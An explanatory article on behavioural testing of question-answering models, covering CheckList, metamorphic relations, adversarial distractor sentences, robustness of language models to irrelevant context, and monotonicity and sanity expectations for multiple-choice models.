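# Behavioural tests of question-answering models: invariance, monotonicity and sanity expectations

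## How a test can judge answers without an answer key

A question-answering model is a program that takes a question, often along with a passage of text, and returns an answer. Researchers usually evaluate these models by running them on questions with known answers and counting how many they get right. In behavioural testing, the tester instead makes a deliberate change to the input, called a perturbation, and runs the model again. The tester then checks whether the model changes or keeps its answer as a competent reader would.

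In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) borrowed behavioural testing from software engineering, where it means checking what a program returns for a given input without looking at its internal structure. Their method, CheckList, includes invariance tests, in which the tester expects the same answer after a perturbation, and directional expectation tests, in which the tester expects the output to change in a stated way. Both kinds work without an answer key, but they require a correct expectation about how the answers to related questions should relate to each other, which is harder to supply than it looks.

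### Two task formats and their scores

A passage of 29 words is enough to show both of the common formats:

> Marta reached the harbour at half past eight. Jonas came ten minutes later. Elena arrived at ten to nine. Anton ran up at nine, as the ferry was leaving.

In the span format, the model answers by picking out a stretch of the passage. If the question is when Marta reached the harbour, the right span is "half past eight". For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had crowdworkers write more than 100,000 such questions about Wikipedia articles. The model has to select from all possible spans in the passage. The usual scores, according to *Text Simplification for Comprehension-based Question-Answering* (2021), are exact match and F1. Exact match gives credit only for the right span. F1 gives partial credit for shared words, and is the harmonic mean of precision (how much of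 the model's span is right) and recall (how much of the right span the model found). A model that returns just "eight" scores zero on exact match, but its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/3, so its F1 is 0.5. Rajpurkar and colleagues reported an F1 of 86.8% for humans, 51.0% for their own model and 20% for a simple baseline.

In multiple-choice question answering, the model chooses from a list of given answers. For example, "Who reached the harbour first?" might come with the options (A) Jonas, (B) Marta, (C) Elena and (D) Anton. If B is correct, the three wrong options are called distractors. In the general task defined by *What do we expect from Multiple-choice QA Systems?* (Shah, Gupta and Roth, 2020), the model receives a question, k options and a supporting context for each option, and must pick the option that the contexts support best. The context may be one passage shared by all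 the options or a set of retrieved sentences for each. RACE is a widely used dataset in this format. *RACE* (2017) presented it as the first large one built from exams meant to test human readers. According to *EMBRACE* (2023), it contains 97,687 questions on 27,933 passages from English exams in China for students aged 12 to 18, and human experts wrote all the questions and their four options.

Accuracy in this format is the share of questions for which the model picks the right option. It means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy of random guessing. With four options, the chance level is 25%. In the span format, it is close to zero. The harbour passage contains 435 different spans, so a random guess would be right about 0.2% of the time.

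Confidence is a different quantity. The model that Shah and colleagues tested computes a score for each option and then turns the scores into shares that sum to 100%, using a function called softmax:

```
confidence in option i = exp(score i) / (exp(score 1) + ... + exp(score k))
```

With scores of 1 for Jonas, 2 for Marta and 0 for each of the others, the shares are about 22%, 61%, 8% and 8%. The model answers "Marta" with 61% confidence. Unlike accuracy, confidence can be computed without an answer key. It can also reveal effects that accuracy misses. For example, a perturbation might cut Marta's share from 61% to 40% without changing the answer. But the shares are only relative. Subtracting ten from every score leaves them unchanged, so a softmax over four implausible options can look just like one over four plausible options.

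### Why accuracy on held-out questions can mislead

Dataset builders normally collect one pool of questions, train the model on most of it and hold out the rest for testing. Holding questions out guards against memorised answers, but not against artifacts, which are patterns that the question writers' habits leave across the whole pool. Suppose exam writers tend to word the right option more carefully, so that the longest option is correct 60% of the time. A model that learned to pick the longest option would score about 60% on the held-out questions, far above chance, without reading a single passage.

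Ribeiro and colleagues point out that held-out sets often contain the same biases as the training data, so accuracy on them can overstate how well a model will do elsewhere. They add that a single aggregate figure is little help in finding where a model fails.

A score above chance on a mutilated question may reflect knowledge of the world rather than artifacts. Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, note that models with no access to the passage answer reading-comprehension questions significantly better than random. They attribute this to world knowledge, and found that people could often answer the same questions as the model without the passage. For example, someone who knows that Paris is the capital of France can answer a question about it without reading a passage, so chance level is the right floor only for someone with no relevant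 knowledge.

Testing the model on new questions from a different source would be one remedy, but somebody would have to write down the right answers.

### The oracle problem and metamorphic relations

Software engineers faced this problem decades earlier. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes a system's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour, and dates the term to work by William Howden in 1978. An answer key is an oracle for the questions it covers. The oracle problem arises when no such procedure exists or when using one is impractical. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called the worst cases "non-testable programs", which people write to find an answer that nobody has yet.

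This problem is acute for language models. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) observe in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* that new text to test them on is abundant, but human labels are scarce and expensive. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) add in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* that many tasks have several acceptable outputs, so even with a labelled example it may be unclear whether an answer is right.

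*Metamorphic Testing*, a technical report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), introduced a way to test a program without knowing the correct output. Suppose a program reports that the shortest route between x and y in a large undirected network has length p. Checking this directly is impractical because there are too many possible routes. But the shortest route from y to x must have the same length, so the tester can run the program in the other direction and compare the two results. If they differ, the tester knows the program is faulty without knowing the true length.

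In another of their examples, a faulty version of a program for solving simultaneous equations returned the correct solution, (0, 0, 1/3), to a system of three equations. Swapping two of the equations cannot change the solution, but after the swap the program reported that there was none. A tester who only substituted the first solution back into the equations could have missed the fault. Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016) point out in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* that checks on mathematical identities existed before the 1998 report. The report extended the idea from identities to relations of any type.

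Such a rule is a metamorphic relation. Cho and colleagues write it as an implication. Let f be the system under test, x₁ the original (or "source") input and x₂ the changed (or "follow-up") input. Then:

```
Rᵢ(x₁, x₂)  ⇒  Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))
```

Whenever the relation Rᵢ holds between the inputs, the relation Rₒ must hold between the outputs. For a paraphrase test, Rᵢ is "x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁" and Rₒ is "f(x₁) = f(x₂)".

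The output relation can be an inequality. Segura and colleagues give the example of a search engine, which should not return more results when the user adds a keyword. A search for "metamorphic" returned about 4.2 million results, and "metamorphic testing" returned 8,380. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) applies such a relation to the model's confidence instead of its answers. If answering question x correctly entails answering question x′ correctly, then by the rules of probability the model's confidence on x must not exceed its confidence on x′. The pairs come from MuSiQue, a dataset with questions that take two steps to answer. Question x is the full question, and x′ is the second step alone, with the right answer to the first step filled in.

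### One question, four changes

The harbour question, "Who reached the harbour first?", can now go through four perturbations.

The tester paraphrases the question as "Which of the four got to the harbour before the others?" and expects the same answer. If the model answers "Marta" to one wording and "Jonas" to the other, at least one answer is wrong, because both wordings ask for the same person. The tester does not need to know who that is. Cho and colleagues found an error this way in a GPT-4 model on a related task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. The model answered "neutral" for a pair of sentences and "entailment" for a paraphrase of the pair. The mismatch was enough to show an error, but a person had to read the sentences to establish that "neutral" was correct.

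The clash does not show that the rewording caused the error. Zheng and colleagues note that a language model may give different outputs to identical prompts, sometimes even with settings that always select the most probable next word. Before attributing the error to the wording, a tester should ask the original question several times.

Replacing "first" with its antonym, "last", should change the answer. Four people arrived at four different times, so nobody was both first and last, and a model that gives the same name twice has made a mistake. Cho and colleagues collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers, including a similar one in which replacing a comparative word in the question with its antonym should change the answer. However, a model can pass this test with two wrong answers, such as "Jonas" to the first question and "Elena" to the second.

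**A deleted distractor.** The tester removes Elena from the options. Marta was still first, so the answer should not change. The tester can do this without an answer key by deleting any option the model did not choose. If the model's first answer was right, the deleted option must have been a distractor, and the model should repeat its answer. If it switches, its two answers cannot both be right.

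In this version the follow-up input depends on the model's earlier output, which the simple implication above does not allow. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018) therefore use a wider definition in *Metamorphic Testing*, a survey written twenty years after the first report. Under their definition, a metamorphic relation may relate inputs and outputs in any way. The tester must also compare names, not option letters, because deleting Jonas moves Marta from B to A.

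When the question is deleted, the model gets only the passage and the four names. All four people appear in the passage and nothing distinguishes one of them as the answer, so a reader could only guess. A model that has to choose will still return a name, and "Marta" is as good a guess as any other. The tester therefore has no expectation about this one answer, but can expect accuracy over many such questions to fall to about the chance level. On 400 questions with four options each, a guesser would get about 100 right, and roughly 95 times in 100 the number would lie between 83 and 117. Counting right answers requires an answer key. This test also falls outside the definition of a metamorphic relation, which has to link the outputs for two or more inputs.

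Whether a reader who can't see the question has any basis for an answer depends on the passage and the options. If option D had been a person the passage never mentions, a sensible reader could have ruled her out, and the chance level for that reader would have been a third.

A model that always answers "B" gets the harbour question right by luck. The table compares it with a model that picks an option at random each time.

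| Perturbation | Expectation | Always "B" | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Same name | Always passes | Passes 25% of the time |
| "First" becomes "last" | Different name | Always fails | Passes 75% of the time |
| Delete an option the model did not choose | Same name | Passes unless the tester deletes A | Passes 33% of the time |
| Delete the question | Accuracy near 25% over many questions | Passes, if right answers are spread evenly over the letters | Passes |

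A model that gives the same answer to every question would pass every test in a suite made up only of paraphrases, synonyms and typing errors, but its accuracy on a balanced set of four-option questions would be 25%. A low failure rate on invariance tests is therefore informative only alongside an accuracy figure or tests in which the answer has to change.

Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. A valid metamorphic relation gives a complete oracle, because correct answers always satisfy it, but not a sound one, because a model that gives the same answer to every question can also satisfy it. Adding relations catches more wrong answers, but not all of them. In their survey, Chen and colleagues cite an experiment on six conventional programs in which three to six diverse relations, on average, revealed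 at least 90% of the faults that a full oracle could detect.

This method assumes that the relation is valid. Chen and colleagues require a metamorphic relation to be a necessary property, one that the tester can deduce from the algorithm the program is supposed to implement. The reversed-route relation meets this requirement because it follows from the meanings of "shortest" and "undirected". The relation "a paraphrase keeps the answer" can't be deduced in this way, because nobody has specified the algorithm for reading a passage, and whether two sentences are paraphrases is a matter of judgement. If that judgement is wrong, the test can fail a model that answered both questions correctly. Cho and colleagues found by manual inspection that such false alarms are common.

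## CheckList and its tests of reading comprehension

CheckList is a method for turning people's judgements about correct reading into large numbers of tests. Ribeiro and colleagues ask the tester to draw up a matrix. Each row is a capability, meaning something a model must be able to do with language, and each column is a type of test. The tester writes one or more tests for each cell, skipping those that make no sense for the task.

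The CheckList paper suggests ten capabilities to start with: vocabulary, taxonomy (synonyms, antonyms and categories), robustness to typing errors and other irrelevant changes, named entities, fairness, the order of events, negation, coreference (working out whom "he" or "she" refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logic. Testers should add others that matter for their own task.

### One test of each type

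Two of the three columns are for invariance tests and directional expectation tests. The other is for minimum functionality tests, which are sets of very simple questions with known answers. They resemble unit tests, which programmers use to check one piece of a program at a time. Making the answer key takes almost no work, because the tester builds the questions from a template that fixes the answer. For example, one template has the passage "{P1} is not a {PROF}, {P2} is" and the question "Who is a {PROF}?" The right answer is always the second person, whatever names and job fill the slots. With 20 names and 10 jobs, this template yields 3,800 questions. CheckList's software fills in the combinations, and a language model suggests more words for the slots, which the tester can accept or reject.

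Another template puts "not" in the question. In one case, the passage says that Aaron is an editor and Mark is an actor, and the question is who is not an actor. The expected answer is Aaron, but BERT-large, a Google language model further trained on SQuAD, answered "Mark".

For an invariance test, Ribeiro and colleagues swapped two adjacent letters in a question about Newcomen engines. The passage gives the engines' "duty", a measure of efficiency, as about 7 million, but adds that most were closer to 5 million. BERT-large answered 7 million when asked for the ideal "duty", but 5 million when asked for the ideal "udty". A reader would understand the question despite the typo, so the answer should have stayed the same.

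A changed answer is not always enough for a failure. Ribeiro and colleagues count an invariance failure only if the prediction changes and its probability also moves by more than 0.1. The rule is easiest to follow in sentiment analysis, where a model judges whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. For two of their models, they treated a probability of positive sentiment between 1/3 and 2/3 as neutral. Suppose that such a model gives a tweet a probability of 0.70, and that somebody then changes a name in it:

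- If the probability falls to 0.64, the label changes from positive to neutral, but the move is only 0.06, so the model passes.
- If it rises to 0.95, the move is large but the label is still positive, so the model passes.
- If it falls to 0.55, the label changes and the move is 0.15, so the model fails.

The rule keeps small changes in output near a boundary from counting as failures, so the published failure rates for invariance tests can be lower than the share of predictions that changed.

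The directional example also comes from sentiment analysis. The tester adds "You are lame." to the end of a tweet addressed to an airline and expects the sentiment not to become more positive. The model fails if its score rises by more than 0.1. Google's commercial sentiment model failed in 34.6% of cases, Amazon's in 5.0% and Microsoft's in 0.8%. This expectation is hard to dispute, since an insult does not make a tweet friendlier, but it is lenient, because a model that ignores the added sentence passes. Shah and colleagues later applied the same kind of directional expectation to the options of multiple-choice questions.

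### BERT-large on reading comprehension

BERT-large scored 93.2 F1 on SQuAD, above the human score. Ribeiro and colleagues published 18 tests of its reading comprehension. Sixteen were minimum functionality tests, two were invariance tests and none were directional tests. The table lists half of them.

| Capability | What the model has to do | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Keep its answer when an irrelevant sentence joins the passage | 9.8% |
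| Robustness | Keep its answer after a typing error in the question | 11.6% |
| Vocabulary | Say who is "less young" after a comparison of two people's ages | 20.0% |
| Taxonomy | Tell who bought an animal and who bought a vehicle | 26.2% |
| Negation | Cope with "not" in the passage | 67.5% |
| Order of events | Say who did something first or last | 82.9% |
| Semantic roles | Keep track of who hates whom among three people | 95.7% |
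| Negation | Cope with "not" in the question | 100% |
| Coreference | Match "he" and "she" to a man and a woman | 100% |

A model can have high accuracy on SQuAD and still fail completely on some of these tests if few SQuAD questions depend on the capabilities being tested. The failures are also too regular to be guesses, since a model choosing between Aaron and Mark at random would have got some of the questions right. A model that ignores "not" and picks the name closest to "actor" would get them all wrong, but the same method would give the right answer to many ordinary questions.

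Failure rates also depend on which names and jobs fill the template, and an average over all of them would hide the differences. When the text said that a man was not a doctor and a woman was, BERT-large wrongly picked the man as the doctor 89.1% of the time. With the sexes reversed, it failed 3.2% of the time. The bias ran the other way for "secretary", where the model wrongly picked the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5%.

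Some failures in the set are weaker evidence against the model than others. One passage says that Jason and Abigail were both journalists and that Abigail is now a model. When asked who is a model, BERT-large returned a long span that begins and ends with "Abigail". The span is badly cut, but it doesn't clearly show that BERT-large misunderstood who changed jobs. In another case, the expected answer is itself questionable. The passage says that Victoria and Alex are friends and that "her mom" is an agent, and the expected answer to "Whose mom is an agent?" is Victoria. But Alex can also be a woman's name, so "her" could refer to either friend.

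### Do people find more bugs with it?

Ribeiro and colleagues ran two studies of CheckList's usefulness. In one, 18 people with at least intermediate experience in language processing spent two hours testing a BERT model that judges whether two questions on the website Quora are duplicates. A third of them got no guidance, a third got short descriptions of the capabilities, and a third got the descriptions along with the template tools. The averages per person were:

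| | No guidance | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Serious bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

A bug counted as serious if the participant rated it at least 3 on a five-point scale, where 3 meant "worth investigating and fixing". Someone who had written none of the tests rated the bugs again and got nearly the same totals. Most of the gain came with the list of capabilities. The templates increased the number of test cases about fortyfold but added less than one serious bug per person. With six people in each group, that difference may be noise. Everyone wrote only minimum functionality tests, so the study provides no evidence about invariance or directional tests.

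The other study was a session of about five hours with the Microsoft team behind one of the commercial sentiment models. The team already tested its model on public benchmarks and on its own sets for negation and emojis. It came up with about 30 tests, and there was time to implement about 20. Half of the 30 were minimum functionality tests, and the rest were split about evenly between the other two types. Some covered things Ribeiro and colleagues had not considered, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou" and complaints that rest on an unstated expectation, such as a customer mentioning that there was no air conditioning. The team found many bugs it had not known about and said it would adopt the method. These results are encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, the researchers helped to implement the tests, and the lead researcher worked for Microsoft.

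### The irrelevant sentence before CheckList

Adding an irrelevant sentence changed BERT-large's answer in 9.8% of cases, a low rate compared with the others. Three years earlier, Jia and Liang (2017) had used the same basic idea to produce one of the best-known failures in the field. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, they added a single sentence to the end of SQuAD passages. One passage mentions that the quarterback John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in that game. The added sentence said that a quarterback called Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". A model that had correctly answered "John Elway" switched to "Jeff Dean".

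Their main procedure, AddSent, makes such sentences in four steps:

1. Change the question so that it asks about something else. A program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about an NBC division and foreign distribution.
2. Pick a fake answer of the same type as the real one, in this case "Central Park".
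3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have crowdworkers correct the grammar, and have others throw out any sentence that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the right answer.

This can leave several sentences for one question. AddSent tries them all on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. It lowered the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4. Jia and Liang also tested AddOneSent, a variant that adds one of the approved sentences at random, and the average still fell to 46.6.

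This test is better founded than most because step 4 specifies when the answer should stay the same and has people check that condition. Jia and Liang also examined 100 of one model's failures by hand and found only one added sentence that contradicted the right answer, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". When human readers were given the altered passages, their F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5 on AddSent, but choosing the worst of several attempts also picks up ordinary mistakes. On AddOneSent, it fell only to 89.2. The models took their wrong answers from the added sentence in 96.6% of their failures, compared with 27.3% for people.

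Jia and Liang argue that these models are overstable rather than too sensitive, even though their answers changed when they should not have. The added sentence resembles the question but concerns a different person, game or company, and the models missed this difference in meaning and treated the sentence as though it answered the question. A model can therefore fail an invariance test because it reacts too little to a change of wording, and the tester cannot tell from the failure rate alone whether it reacts too little or too much.

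Training on such sentences seemed to help at first, raising one model's F1 on AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4. Jia and Liang then used different fake answers and put the added sentence at the beginning of the passage instead of the end, and the retrained model had an F1 of 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence of a passage and to reject names like Jeff Dean.

The same caution applies to a small project, *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, in which Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) tested ELECTRA-base, a model with 110 million parameters. The model got 85.5% exact match on SQuAD and 68.9% on AddSent. After training on a mixture that was one-fifth AddSent examples, it scored 90.0% and 88.4%. The researchers did not repeat the test with new fake answers and a new position. They also used 10,570 ordinary training questions, exactly the size of the SQuAD development set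 on which they tested, so the model may have seen some of the test questions.

### Irrelevant text and large language models

Large language models often receive retrieved documents, old conversations and the output of other programs along with the question, so their input often includes irrelevant text. Evidence from 2026 indicates that this text has little effect on the average score of the better models but changes many individual answers.

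The cleanest test comes from Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, who extend CheckList's invariance expectation to long contexts. They put about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of invented words, made of random letters, in front of questions from four benchmarks. This leaves little room to argue about correct reading, because a string of nonsense cannot change what the right answer is. To allow for chance variation between runs, they asked each question 20 times without the nonsense and 20 times with it, using ten different strings. They then computed:

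```
change on question i  =  accuracy on i with nonsense  −  accuracy on i without it
instability           =  average size of the change, ignoring its sign
```

If the nonsense lowers a model's accuracy on one question from 90% to 50% and raises it on another from 40% to 80%, the average stays at 65%, but the instability is 40 points. Another measure, worst-tail degradation, is the average drop on the 10% of questions where accuracy fell most. Zhang and colleagues subtracted from both measures the amount that repeated sampling alone would produce.

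On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the average accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-4.1 did not change, but its instability was 4.3 points and its accuracy fell by 19.7 points on the worst-hit tenth of the questions. The newer gpt-5.5 was steadier, with an instability of 2.4 points and a drop of 10.0 points on the worst-hit tenth. Mistral-Large-3 lost 47.3 points on the worst-hit tenth. Average accuracy did change in some cases, falling by 5.9 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on short factual questions and rising by 8.5 points for a small Gemini model on graduate-level science.

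On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between models in which questions changed was 0.00, whereas bad questions should have affected different models alike. Questions that judges had flagged as ambiguous were also no more likely to change than others. A model's own uncertainty was somewhat related to the size of the change, but not to its direction.

Most of these models ran without step-by-step reasoning, so the results look worse than they would in much everyday use. Prompting gpt-4.1 to reason first cut its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail drop from 19.7 to 6.4.

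Added text lowers scores far more when it resembles the question, as it did in 2017. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added three kinds of text to eleven datasets: random documents, random chat histories and "hard negatives", which a language model writes to seem relevant to the question without helping to answer it. The average score of Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with random documents, 62.5 with random chats and 48.0 with hard negatives. However, these averages include tests of tool use and of attitudes such as self-preservation. On the three datasets that involve answering questions from documents, random documents lowered the model's score by between 0.5 and 3.0 points, while hard negatives lowered it by about 50 points on two and 1.6 on the third.

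Lee and colleagues report a fall of up to 80%, the largest being for a model with eight billion parameters. They average scores using the harmonic mean, which one very low score can pull down, and this model's score on one tool-use task fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The arithmetic mean of the same eleven scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, or about 45%.

Lee and colleagues filtered out texts that helped with the answer, but their hard negatives may still include texts that contradict it. Jia and Liang's crowdworkers, by contrast, removed sentences that contradicted the answer. A model that follows a document stating a wrong answer has been misled, but whether a competent reader would have resisted depends on how far that reader should trust the documents. A tester has to decide how much trust is appropriate before calling such a text irrelevant.

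Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, show that the effect of adding text before a prompt depends heavily on the kind of text. They measured the score that small open models give to "Berlin" as the next word after "The capital of Germany is", before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In their worked example, putting "Computers are useful." in front lowered the score by 1.1, which cuts the odds of "Berlin" to a third against any word whose score stays the same. "Calculator." lowered it by only 0.2, and the false statement that the capital is Munich lowered it by 2.6. But "The capital of France is Paris." raised it by 1.8, presumably because it demonstrates the pattern, although it contains no information about Germany.

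They traced part of the harm to about ten attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. These heads copied material from the irrelevant sentence and also contributed less to the right answer. Blocking them from attending to the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on four tasks. Zhang and colleagues doubt that copying explains all of the harm, because their invented words share almost nothing with the questions or the answers.

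### What the method leaves to the tester

CheckList organises testers' ideas but does not check them. People still choose the capabilities, write the templates and decide how the model should behave, and the Microsoft session showed that even the method's inventors could easily miss something. *AutoTestForge* (2025) adds that templates are complicated to design and that it is hard to capture how capabilities interact. For example, a model might handle negation and coreference separately but fail on a sentence that needs both.

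A model can pass a test for a fault and still have that fault. The three commercial sentiment models correctly rated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the models could still be unfair, though not enough to fail such a simple check.

Failures also need careful interpretation, because templates are much simpler than real text. Two research models in the same study failed basic negation templates but got 91.5% and 93.9% right on real film-review sentences containing a negation. Ribeiro and colleagues take this as a reason to test capabilities in isolation, since real sentences often contain other clues to the answer. The gap also makes the failure rate on templates a poor estimate of how often a model will go wrong in use.

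Models can appear more robust when perturbations come from real text. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) replaced SQuAD passages with other versions from Wikipedia's edit history, keeping only questions whose reference answers still appeared in the passage. Sixteen BERT-type models lost at most 3.06% of their F1, even on answerable questions alone. Some edits turned wrong answers into right ones. Large language models also made errors on cases selected because they had caused errors in the smaller models, but such a selection cannot show how common the errors are.

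For large language models, testers have kept CheckList's matrix but changed how they write and score the tests. *AutoTestForge* mentions two systems, TestAug and SYNTHEVAL, that use language models to reduce how much people have to write. Scoring is harder than for a sentiment label or a span, because two free-form answers can share no words and still agree. Another language model can judge whether the answers agree, but *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) warns that such judges are biased by the order and length of answers. It recommends combining these judges with fixed rules, reference answers, human decisions and repeated runs.

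Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, avoided the scoring problem by using yes/no questions. They applied adapted CheckList perturbations to 50 questions and tested GPT-4o and Gemini-2.0-Flash. With a supporting context and no worked examples in the prompt, the models passed 94% and 92% of the tests with typing errors, but only 84% and 64% of those with negation. Each question is worth two percentage points, so only the larger gaps are meaningful.

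Some of the typing-error failures are plain mistakes. Without a context, Gemini-2.0-Flash reversed its answer about whether a military academy would reject an applicant with multiple sclerosis when "sclerosis" was misspelled "scleorsis". The negation results are less clear. Racharak and colleagues' formula for negation requires the opposite answer, yet their example changes "common" to "not uncommon", which means nearly the same thing. GPT-4o answered "yes" when asked whether Orange County requires aeroplanes to be quiet and "no" when the word was "silent". Racharak and colleagues count this as an inconsistency, but both answers may well be right, because no aeroplane is silent and a county can require quiet ones without requiring silence.

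## Three expectations for multiple-choice models

Testers usually decide what to expect one test at a time. Shah and colleagues started from general rules instead. They wrote down three expectations for any multiple-choice model that understands language, and then designed perturbations to check them:

- Monotonicity: performance should not drop when a tester changes a distractor to make it even less likely to be correct.
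- Sanity: the model should perform poorly when the input is trivially insufficient to answer.
- Reading: the model should choose only an answer that the supplied context supports, so it should perform poorly when the context contains nothing useful.

They regard monotonicity and sanity as "necessary axioms". They concede that the reading expectation depends on how one defines the task, because one could also ask a model to use the context when there is one and its stored knowledge otherwise. They chose the stricter definition because they think relying on supplied text is a better measure of language understanding, and because it allows a fair comparison between models with a lot of stored knowledge and models with little.

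### RoBERTa's results

Shah and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large, a refined version of BERT trained on much more text, on three datasets. Every question in RACE, the collection of English exams, has four options, because its builders discarded questions with any other number. The second dataset, *QASC* (Khot, Clark and colleagues, 2019), has 9,980 school science questions with eight options each. A reader can usually answer them by combining two facts. The third, ARISTO, is a collection of science questions from standardised tests, based on the one used in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019). In that earlier version, only 39 of 9,366 questions have three or five options instead of four, and random guessing would score 25.02%.

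Shah and colleagues tested monotonicity by turning one distractor into a copy of the question and replacing that option's context with the question repeated ten times. They tested sanity by blanking either the question or the text of all the options, and they tested reading by blanking the contexts. The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent.

| Input | ARISTO | RACE | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|
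| Unchanged | 78.3 | 84.8 | 85.2 |
| One distractor becomes a copy of the question | 25.4 | 45.8 | 7.9 |
| Options blank | 46.8 | – | 50.2 |
| Question blank | 55.3 | 62.8 | 34.3 |
| Contexts blank | 63.8 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| Chance level | about 25 | 25 | 12.5 |

RACE has no figure for blank options because its four options share one passage, so the model would receive four identical inputs.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the model meets none of the three expectations and exploits artifacts in the datasets instead of solving the task. Its fall from 85.2% to 7.9% on QASC and its score of 55.3% on ARISTO when given no question are both striking, but they need different explanations, and only the fall on QASC is clearly a failure of reading.

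### Why a weaker distractor should not hurt

This RoBERTa model never sees the options side by side. It reads one context, the question and one option, computes a score for that option, and starts again with the next:

```
score i = f(context i, question, option i)
```

Softmax then converts the scores into probabilities, and the model picks the most probable option. Changing one distractor can change only that distractor's score, but a change in that score changes every option's probability.

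Suppose the harbour question from earlier gets scores of 3 for Marta, who is the right answer, 1 for Jonas, 0.5 for Elena and 0 for Anton. Marta's share is then:

```
unchanged:             exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(1) + exp(0.5) + exp(0)) = 0.79
Jonas deleted:         exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(0.5) + exp(0))          = 0.88
Jonas's score now 4:   exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(4) + exp(0.5) + exp(0)) = 0.26
```

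Deleting Jonas removes a positive number from the denominator, so Marta's share must rise. She also stays in first place, because no other score changes. For a model of this kind, deleting a distractor can never make a right answer wrong, but it can make a wrong answer right if the model had picked that distractor. Accuracy over a whole dataset can therefore only rise or stay the same. This follows from the arithmetic alone, so it would hold even if the scores had nothing to do with the question.

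Replacing a distractor has no such guarantee, because the new text gets a new score. If the text that replaces "Jonas" scores 4, it gets a probability of 71% and the model answers wrongly. If it scores below 3, Marta stays ahead. To meet the monotonicity expectation, the scoring function should therefore not give the replacement a higher score than the original distractor when the replacement is less likely to be right.

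When replacing a distractor with a copy of the question turns a right answer into a wrong one, the model must have picked the copy, because it had already ranked the other distractors below the right option. Accuracy on QASC fell by 77.3 points, so the model switched from the right answer to the copy on at least 77.3% of the questions. The corresponding minimum is 52.9% for ARISTO and 39.0% for RACE. A random guesser would pick the copy about a quarter of the time, but the model picked it more than half the time on ARISTO, so its 25.4% accuracy there doesn't reflect guessing.

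Adding a distractor is the reverse of deleting one, so it can only lower accuracy or leave it unchanged. Clark and colleagues added four distractors to each of their questions, and their RoBERTa model's accuracy fell by more than 40 points. They call this comparison unfair because they chose the distractors that most confused that model. After further training on such questions, accuracy was 59.5% with eight options and 69.1% with the original four. Some of the remaining mistakes are hard to excuse. For example, when asked for the condition of the air outdoors at a certain time of day, the model answered "weather" with four options and "gradient" with eight. Still, some loss is expected because every extra option is another chance to go wrong, so a loss after replacing one distractor with a worse one is stronger evidence of a fault in the model.

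None of these guarantees survives in a model that reads all the options together, as a large language model does when it gets the whole list in one prompt. Each score then depends on the full list:

```
score i = f(context, question, option 1, ..., option k)
```

If the tester deletes Jonas, the scores for Marta and Elena may both move, and nothing in the arithmetic stops them from changing places.

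A sensible reader can also break the rule. Suppose a question asks how somebody travelled, and the options are "by cab", "by taxi", "by tram" and "by boat". A student who knows that only one option is correct can rule out the cab and the taxi, because they are the same thing, and choose between the other two. If the tester replaces "by cab" with "by submarine", a less plausible distractor, the student can no longer rule out the taxi this way, and may do worse if their memory of the passage is shaky. Such cases must be rare, and one could object that comparing options is exam technique and not reading. But because of them, monotonicity is not quite an axiom, though it is a very reasonable expectation about average performance.

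### The copied question and its copied context

A human reader would not accept "Who reached the harbour first?" as an answer to that same question, so the copied question is a hopeless distractor, as the test requires. But Shah and colleagues changed two things at once. They replaced the option with the question, and they replaced the option's context with ten copies of the question to approximate the length of a typical context. They report only the combined effect, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. On RACE, the perturbation also breaks the exam's format, because one option now comes with a different passage from the other three.

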